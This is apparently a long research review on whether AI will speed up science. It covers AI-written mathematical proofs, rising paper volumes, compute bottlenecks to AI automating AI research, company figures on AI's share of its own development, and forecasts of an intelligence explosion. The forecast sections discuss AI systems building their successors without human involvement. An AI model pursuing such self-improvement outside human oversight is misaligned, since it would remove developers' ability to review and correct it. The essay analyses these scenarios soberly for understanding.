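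Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof. He expects acceptance to take time. Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut, was overwhelmed just going through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

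Human checking therefore seems to be the limit for results without a formal proof. This may not last, because AI can also write formal proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. If that ratio held elsewhere, formal checking would add only about a fifth to the time. It may not hold, since in some areas of mathematics someone must first define the basic concepts in Lean.

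Lean confirms that a formal proof establishes the statement as written, but a mathematician still has to check that this is the intended statement. One wrong definition can make a hard problem trivial. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the whole proof.

Understanding what a correct result means takes longer. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Thang Luong, who leads a project on AI proofs at Google DeepMind, had warned in July of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Narayanan and Kapoor expressed a similar fear when they wrote about Thurston's hard-to-follow proofs.

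How much this matters depends on what someone wants from mathematics. An engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm always works can use a formally checked theorem that nobody understands, and so can another AI system searching for new proofs. Progress might become very fast for both. A mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true will have to wait until somebody, possibly an AI system, explains it well.

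The release also includes only the results OpenAI considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the thousands of problems the model failed to solve as well. Without them, mathematicians can't tell whether the model does equally well at all kinds of problem or succeeds mainly at those that suit its methods. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but the comparison is inexact because a family can cover several related questions.

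### More papers on fewer topics

Outside mathematics, few results come with anything like a formal proof, so journals depend on people to check them. AI is increasing the number of papers these reviewers have to read. Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI in their work in 2025, up from 37% the year before. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

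In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) compared authors' output before and after their abstracts began to show signs of AI writing. Afterward, they posted about a third more papers in an archive used mainly by physicists and computer scientists, and over 50% more in archives for biology and the social sciences. Some of them may have started using AI because they had more to write up, which would make its effect look larger than it was.

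Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good prose has become a misleading sign of good research. Papers with more complex language were more likely to get into a journal if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Reviewers and editors could once set aside some weak papers after a page or two, but may now have to read further. Funders have the same problem, and Google DeepMind reports that Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants.

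NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that the physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to write 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months, on subjects from the life histories of trees to word stress in 6,072 languages. By his own account, the results were often correct but unremarkable. An ecologist told him that other ecologists would probably be unimpressed by one of them, then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz can judge Claude's claims in physics, but he admits that he tends to agree with it in unfamiliar fields.

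AI systems can already write papers that pass some peer reviews. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI wrote a workshop paper that passed a first round of peer review, which almost a third of the human-written papers failed. But workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and reviewers rejected two other papers that Sakana had submitted.

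*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI also affects which questions scientists study. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and applied it to 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

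Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using software to map papers so that those on similar subjects lie close together. Papers that used AI covered a range about 4.6% narrower than the same number of papers that did not. Later papers that built on the AI research also cited one another 22% less than those that built on other research. This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists towards the same well-studied problems.

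AI probably doesn't cause most of the threefold difference in papers. Scientists with large, well-funded laboratories publish more and can more easily hire someone who knows machine learning. Someone who writes many papers also has more chances to use AI in one of them. The narrowing is less open to this objection because it was measured by comparing papers instead of people, but the effect is small, and the 4.6% estimate depends on how well the map captures what papers are about.

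Most of these papers are also from before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant training a model on a large dataset. General assistants may have a different effect, since a scientist can use one on almost any question. Fengli Xu, a co-author of the study, told Sciencenews.dk (*Using AI gives researchers a career boost*) that few hands go up when he asks an audience whether AlphaFold would help with their research. When he asks whether a junior doctoral student would help, 80% to 90% say yes.

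In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, which covers these newer tools, most scientists said AI had broadened research agendas and made them more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both could be true, because an AI assistant trained on work from many fields can suggest a method from a distant one, while a scientist who needs to publish may use it to finish the obvious project sooner. In that case, the shift toward safer projects would come as much from how universities reward scientists as from AI.

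AI could reduce reviewers' workload as well as add to it. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used it to assess manuscripts, although some journals restrict or ban this. In one of Schwartz's projects, an AI system checked the data and code behind 4,452 economics papers, far more than any journal's staff could go through in a summer.

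## AI research as a test case

To test a new way of training an AI model, a researcher writes a program, runs it on computer chips and measures how well the resulting model performs. Because the experiments are computations, they need no mice, patients or telescopes, and researchers spend little time waiting for natural processes. If thinking is the main limit on research, AI should speed up this field more than almost any other experimental science.

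Progress in this field can also feed back into it, because better AI software could do more of the research on the next version. Good described this loop in 1965. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI would improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Many forecasts of a sudden acceleration in science begin with such an explosion.

The main objection is that researchers need computing power to run their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. A company that gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips could design far more experiments than it could run.

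### The computing-power argument

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks this objection is the best one, though he doubts that it succeeds. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, states it with the same kind of average that Jones uses, but with only two inputs:

pace of progress = (s × K^θ + (1 − s) × L^θ)^(1/θ)

K is the computing power for experiments, L is cognitive labour, and s is the weight of computing power in the average. K, L and the pace are all set to 1 at today's levels. If θ is below zero and labour grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^θ approaches zero, so the pace can't exceed s^(1/θ). Davidson gives the two inputs equal weight (s = 0.5), so when θ = −0.2, the limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace.

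| θ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Economists' estimates of θ for labour and equipment in ordinary industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made the argument using a value of −0.4, estimated from American manufacturing. At that value, progress would be less than six times faster even with an unlimited number of superhuman researchers.

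A ceiling of 32 would still allow ten years of progress in under four months. But the pace could not keep rising, and it would fall if the remaining improvements became harder to find.

The assumption of equal weights matters as much as θ. If a company divides its budget well, each input's weight should match its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If computing power has the remaining two thirds of the weight, the ceiling at θ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

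A reader who commented on Davidson's post pointed out a deeper problem with the formula. The reader imagined a company that has today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. With θ = −0.4 and equal weights, the formula implies that no number of brilliant colleagues could make progress at this company even six times faster than Bob makes it alone. Real companies with the same chips are obviously much more than six times faster than Bob. The formula therefore can't hold with equal weights at every starting point, and nobody knows whether equal weights are right for today's companies.

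### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a θ closer to zero in AI research than in factories. Economists usually estimate θ from cases where labour per machine changes by about a factor of two, but the argument applies those estimates to changes of a thousandfold or more. The estimates also cover extra workers, but not workers who think better or faster. Finally, bottlenecks tend to weaken over the years as factories reorganise, and fast AI researchers might reorganise in weeks.

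This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate from manufacturing. But an estimate can be too low as well as too high, so this is a weaker reason to expect the true number to be near zero.

Davidson also argues that small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers make training twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as big as the largest models and grow with them. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet progress did not slow.

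That reply has some force, but the leading companies were also adding staff quickly during those years, which may have made up for the missing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite more direct evidence on the other side. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors found that better methods for the main stage of training made large models about 2.5 times more efficient each year, but small ones only 1.5 times. Researchers who tested everything on small models would miss some of those gains. But the pattern may partly reflect which methods researchers chose to look for, since those who expect more chips every year have little reason to look for methods that work well on few.

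Davidson's other main reply is that better researchers would choose better experiments, make fewer mistakes and stop failing runs early. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

He concludes that θ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI software will at some point improve 100,000-fold within a year without new chips. He describes the post as "thrown together quickly". He also says that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little in the early stages, but with a thousand times more labour, the pace is already 10 times today's at −0.2 and 32 times at 0.

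### Interviews and spending records

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked each of them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much cognitive labour. Computing power would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

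The researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

The researchers disagreed about how much more progress better thinking could get from the same chips. One thought people were already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limited how much better anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing more of those could help a great deal. Small experiments are already standard, and faster programming would allow many more of them. But one researcher warned that some methods work only in large models. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers improved GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

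With equal weights and 900 times the labour, a twofold speedup corresponds to a θ of about −1 and a twentyfold speedup to about −0.07. The interviews are therefore consistent with nearly the whole disputed range of θ. Forethought also found the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well computing power can substitute for researchers from companies' spending. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, the two inputs are probably substitutes.

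In the first calculation, a 1% fall in the price of computing power relative to wages went with a 2.6% rise in computing power per researcher. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.6 and would mean there is no ceiling.

The second calculation used the number of experiments close in size to the largest models instead of raw computing power. The cost of such experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers because the models kept growing, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

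Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, which makes it very hard to learn how companies respond to changes in it. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated the price of computing power. A different calculation changed it from 2.58 to 0.89, which corresponds to a θ of −0.12 and makes the inputs weak complements.

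Whether an explosion can happen depends heavily on the answer. In the growth equation, research effort rises with knowledge, because better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If those researchers can substitute for experiments, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1. The chip industry's values, 0.8 and 1, would easily meet that condition. If they can't, φ alone must exceed 1. But if φ exceeded 1, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

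Newer work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, models when AI can replace human thinking in AI research. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, though it acknowledges that a shortage could slow progress.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, found a way to avoid estimating θ. They ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly better. That increase would already include the effect of any bottleneck.

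They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

- The improvement in software for a given increase in research effort. They put this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The gain in ability from better software. Making software 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index.
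- The increase in research effort from each extra point. Nobody has measured this directly.

Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

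The conclusion is less certain than the two percentages make it seem, because some estimates of how quickly software improves are as high as tenfold a year. With tenfold improvement and the same growth in effort, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the paper's estimate of the current rate.

However, the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only the output of staff, not all research effort. If staff account for only a third of that effort, 9% becomes about 3%. The rate could also have changed recently without the average over 16 points showing it. If staff productivity had doubled over the last four points, the rate for staff over those points would be 19% per point. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI that writes code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

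Even a loop that sustained itself at first might not last. AI may be good at improving some parts of the software but not others. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, improvements can at most double its speed.

Faster AI research might also do less for other sciences than people expect. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in tasks where a computer can score the result, such as mathematics and programming. An AI that became much better at making AI training more efficient could still be poor at judging which protein a drug should target.

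### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. Most of the figures below come from its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The last comes from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports on an index Anthropic introduced in September.

| What Anthropic reports | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of new code | May 2026 | Lines added to the company's main code |
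| Engineers added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | April to June 2026 | Lines per engineer |
| Research staff produced about 4 times as much | March 2026 | The median guess of 130 employees |
| Claude made a training program run 52 times faster | April 2026 | One exercise on a small model |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 | Work where Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises |

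Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. It also warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as typical, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program was. The fairer comparison is with a skilled person, who would need four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster.

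Claude is now at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research, according to Mint, but humans are still involved in every area the company measured.

None of these figures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, reports Anthropic's estimates of growth on the Capabilities Index. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The estimates differ so much because both depend heavily on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. A jump like that could come from a larger training run rather than from AI's help with research.

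Mythos Preview also came out only two months after Opus 4.6, which is too short a time to show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, let alone one that AI caused.

Anthropic's other figures do not imply a doubling either. Suppose its staff produce four times as much, but their work has a weight of one third and computing power has a weight of two thirds. By Davidson's formula, progress would then be 1.6 times faster if θ is 0, 1.5 times if θ is −0.2 and 1.3 times if θ is −1. Anthropic has also noticed new bottlenecks. Its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have many more ideas than they can pursue.

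All of these figures come from a company that sells the AI in question. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to make such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

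Staff surveys can also be unreliable. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's surveys. It also says that Anthropic paid too little attention to the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

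### Two rejected papers

An outside test gives a better idea of which parts of AI research AI can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to control an AI model's personality, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate access to chips. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results.

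The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They said the experiments were poorly motivated and did not support the conclusions.

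The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When an AI reviewer repeatedly told the agents that their papers were not good enough, they mainly added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments.

Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They lacked judgement about which experiments to run and when to start again. Davidson's argument that better researchers would get more out of the same chips depends on this judgement.

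The study is small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems, but stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The researchers also don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these.

Anthropic thinks most AI research doesn't depend on major new ideas, because these come years apart and the rest of the work consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Its agents do much better when researchers can measure success with a score. One project aimed to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two people closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could achieve. Claude agents closed 97%, using about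 $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice. An AI judge preferred the next step suggested by Mythos Preview 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

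## What forecasts of rapid acceleration assume

Forecasts of rapid acceleration usually predict that AI will take over AI research and so improve very quickly, and that the resulting systems will then speed up the rest of science and the economy. The second prediction doesn't follow from the first, because most other sciences need more than computer chips.

### Years of AI progress in months

The most prominent recent forecast is mainly about progress in AI itself. On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) warned in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that only thousands of people work on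 the most advanced AI today, and that copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that in one of their scenarios, a year of advances takes weeks.

They don't claim this is certain. According to Olson, they accept that too little computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it.

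Going from thousands of researchers to millions multiplies labour by about 1,000. By Davidson's formula with equal weights, this would make AI progress 32 times faster if θ is 0, but only 10 times faster if θ is −0.2. Fitting a year of progress into four weeks requires a 13-fold speedup. The scenario therefore needs weak bottlenecks, AI researchers who are much better than people as well as more numerous, or many more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI figure in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At that rate, it grows by only about 10% in four weeks.

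In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, 300,000 copies of an AI system each think about 50 times as fast as a person, but AI software improves only about 50 times as fast as before because the company is short of chips for experiments. The scenario therefore includes a bottleneck, but a weaker one than Davidson's formula gives at a θ of −0.2, which caps the speedup at 32 times.

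In December 2025 the group released a new model that forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. The date moved mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before full automation. The group revises its dates regularly, but this revision is the most relevant here because it concerns how much partial automation speeds up research.

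Even a very fast intelligence explosion inside AI companies might take time to affect anything else. *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (Moskovsky Komsomolets, 2026), which summarises an article in The Guardian, reports that Hinton and his co-authors call the wider consequences uncertain, partly because people would have to build supply chains for any new technology.

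### Fifty to a hundred years of biology

Amodei's forecast is about biology, which has much harder physical limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a speedup of 5 to 20 times. He thought the speedup would be limited because researchers need a certain number of successive rounds of experiments to learn what they can't deduce. He was therefore very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, but he was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, because laboratories could pursue many lines of research at once.

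This position is more careful than the headline number suggests, but Amodei's forecast includes cures as well as discoveries. He expects AI to eliminate most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. Drugs have recently taken an average of 10.5 years to get from first trial to approval, so at that rate even a drug that entered trials on the first day would not be approved within ten years. His forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials, like those for the Covid-19 vaccines. Nobody could confirm within ten years that people now live to 150, so doctors would need an early sign of slower ageing, and regulators would have to accept it as evidence.

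In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, and that economic growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible. In his interview with Patel soon afterwards, he stressed that companies take time to adopt even very good AI.

Some people who expect faster change think Amodei is too cautious, because he seems to imagine AI staying slightly better than the best scientists for five to ten years. If AI can design better AI, the systems at the end of that period might be far more capable than those at the start. In a footnote, Amodei agrees that AI will probably keep improving, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine, because experiments and other limits will hold it back. His critics answer that nobody has ever put so much thought into getting round those limits, so he can't know that they will hold. That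 is true, but nobody else can know whether they will hold either.

In Jones's model, this disagreement matters little until AI has taken over most of the work. If people still do half of the research tasks they do today, research with infinitely good machines would be only about a third faster than with machines 100 times better than today's. If people do only a tenth of those tasks, it would be nearly four times as fast.

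### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought make the broader claim that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Forethought writes in a summary of the paper that the acceleration may well begin before 2030.

The argument for rapid acceleration starts with growth rates. The number of human researchers grows about 4% a year. AI's research effort, measured by how many people it would take to do the same thinking, grows an estimated 25-fold a year. This is because each year the computing power available to run AI rises 2.5-fold, and each unit of it can run ten times as many systems of the same ability. Once AI does as much research thinking as people do, the total would grow at close to the AI rate.

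MacAskill and Moorhouse then use a version of the growth equation to calculate how much effort a century of progress would take, allowing for researchers duplicating one another's work and for discoveries getting harder. They conclude that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI effort rises ten-million-fold.

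The figure of 600 depends heavily on λ, the exponent for duplicated work. If λ is 0.45, as in Price's model of people reaching for apples, and human research effort would otherwise grow 4% a year, effort would have to rise about 60,000-fold. That is still far less than ten million, so duplicated work alone does not undermine the forecast.

A shortage of experiments could limit how much AI speeds up science. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and allow for it by requiring ten times as much thinking as their simple model does. By Davidson's formula, increasing the pace tenfold takes 100 times as much thinking when θ is 0 and about 800 times as much when θ is −0.2, so their allowance is about right if θ is −0.2. But if θ is −0.4, no amount of thinking can increase the pace tenfold while the supply of experiments stays the same.

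MacAskill and Moorhouse expect researchers to run more experiments and learn more from each one. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones. People could also move from desk research to running experiments, with AI scientists managing them. These are good reasons to expect a large speedup, but we can't estimate its size from them.

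### Robots

Robots could replace the people who run experiments, and could build more laboratories and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an "industrial explosion". In the past, each new machine needed people to operate it, so owners gained little from having more machines than workers. If robots could do nearly all physical work, the number of factories could keep growing without more people.

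MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that a general-purpose robot of early 2025 was about as dexterous as a very drunk person. They think the main obstacles are control, which better AI should improve, and cost, which should fall as production grows. They cite solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a fall of about 27% each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, their price would fall tenfold once manufacturers had made about 150 times as many as they have so far. People would have to help build the first generations of robots, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start.

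Robots that could do laboratory work might take over almost all of today's research tasks. But they would still have to wait for mice to grow up, and they would need permission to give patients an untested drug.

### The bottleneck in the economy

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average, so slow fields can't hold it down to their own speed. They say there could be a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made none, as long as mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced quickly enough. Whether that is right depends on what people want from progress, since a hundred years of mathematics would not make up for a lack of new medicines to someone with cancer.

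Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play a Beethoven piece as it did in the composer's day, while factories make far more per hour of work. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on things that don't, such as concerts, teaching and nursing. Those sectors then have more influence on overall economic growth.

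Suppose half of an economy's work goes into goods whose production becomes 20% more efficient every year, because AI has transformed the research behind them. The other half goes into services, where efficiency rises by 1% a year, and people always want goods and services in the same proportions. Total output per hour grows by nearly 10% in the first year and by an average of 6.5% a year over the first decade. It then grows by only 2.3% a year in the second decade and 1.3% in the third. By then, nearly everybody works in services, so making goods more efficiently barely raises total output.

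Real consumers are more flexible, so growth would fall less sharply. Still, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that the limit on growth may be "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back research within each field, and slow fields hold back the economy. Living standards would not rise ten times as fast unless AI made research ten times faster in most fields. He thinks health works the same way. People need several organs to stay alive, so a cure for heart disease adds fewer years if cancer and dementia remain.

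This argument applies more to forecasts of economic growth than to forecasts about science, because AI could transform several sciences within a decade without much effect on growth.

### The debate over explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Matt Clancy, who studies the economics of innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and Epoch AI, debated whether AI would cause "explosive growth". They defined this as growth at least ten times as fast as in the past century, for at least ten years. An economy growing at 20% a year would grow as much in a decade as it would in about 90 years at the usual 2%. Assuming AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

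Clancy used a simple model based on the work of Aghion and his co-authors. In this model, inventing new technology takes many tasks, and none can be skipped. If machines take over half of them, people can concentrate on the rest and finish in half the time. Suppose that each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, and each remaining task takes 1% more work because inventions get harder. The two effects cancel out and growth stays steady, much as it did during the twentieth century. For growth to explode, machines have to take over tasks much faster than before, or take over all of them.

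Besiroglu accepted that logic but expected automation to speed up. Each earlier machine replaced a small part of the work, and companies had to reorganise around it at considerable expense. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and companies can make more copies of it just by buying more chips. He argued that even if a quarter of all tasks always remained beyond AI, automating the rest could multiply output tenfold or a hundredfold.

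How far this is true depends on θ. Starting from no automation, unlimited machine ability at 75% of tasks raises output 16-fold if θ is −1, but only fourfold in Clancy's model, where the slowest task limits output. The effect on annual growth also depends on how long the increase takes. A 16-fold increase adds about 15 percentage points to annual growth if spread over 20 years, but less than 3 if spread over a century.

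They also disagreed about how much running experiments in parallel could reduce waiting. Besiroglu suggested that engineers could launch a hundred different rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again a year later. This would be wasteful, but a much richer economy could afford it. Clancy replied that nobody knows how much researchers could learn this way. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", including missing data, planning permission, professional licences and plants that take a season to grow. He thought these would probably prevent explosive growth together, though he didn't think any one of them would do so alone.

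Clancy's best evidence is that decades of automation have not made growth accelerate. This is weaker evidence about AI that can do almost everything, because no earlier machine came close to that. By the end, Besiroglu considered any probability from 25% to 75% reasonable.

He has since distinguished an intelligence explosion from explosive economic growth, which people often treat as one idea. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Ege Erdil said they did not find the first plausible but were convinced the second would come, with timelines of 2045 or later. They have a financial interest in that future because they founded a company that aims to automate all work. But their position is consistent, because if AI research needs more chips and science needs more laboratories, growth might accelerate only once machines can build both.

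### The case for a slower change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use those products well. American factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

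People who expect AI to be adopted slowly could be right even if AI research accelerates enormously, since adoption is a separate step. They must assume that people will continue to decide how to use AI and will have to reorganise their work around it. The small rise in software releases supports their view. Scientists' rapid uptake of AI assistants counts somewhat against it, though using an assistant is much easier than redesigning a laboratory.

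CSET reports that some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Acemoglu made one of the lowest numerical forecasts. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably affect, about 4.6%, by an average saving of about 14%. He took the saving from early studies of AI assistants, and the agents of late 2026 can do much more. The calculation also leaves out any effect on the pace of discovery, so it does little to show whether AI will speed up science.

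### How much AI would have to take over

The table below uses Jones's formula to make a rough comparison of the forecasts. It is an illustration, not an estimate, and assumes that θ is −1, a third of research spending goes on machines, and machines already do half of all tasks. The last two columns show the share of today's human research tasks that AI would have to take over. In the first of these columns, AI and all other equipment become infinitely good. In the second, half of the tasks that machines already do, such as collecting light with a telescope, stay as they are.

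| Forecast | Speedup | Share AI must take over if all equipment improves without limit | Share if half of the existing machine tasks do not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | 5 to 20 | 33% to 66% | 58% to 91% |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century of technology in a decade | 10 | 53% | 78% |
| Besiroglu: economic growth of 20% a year | 10, in nearly every field | 53% | 78% |
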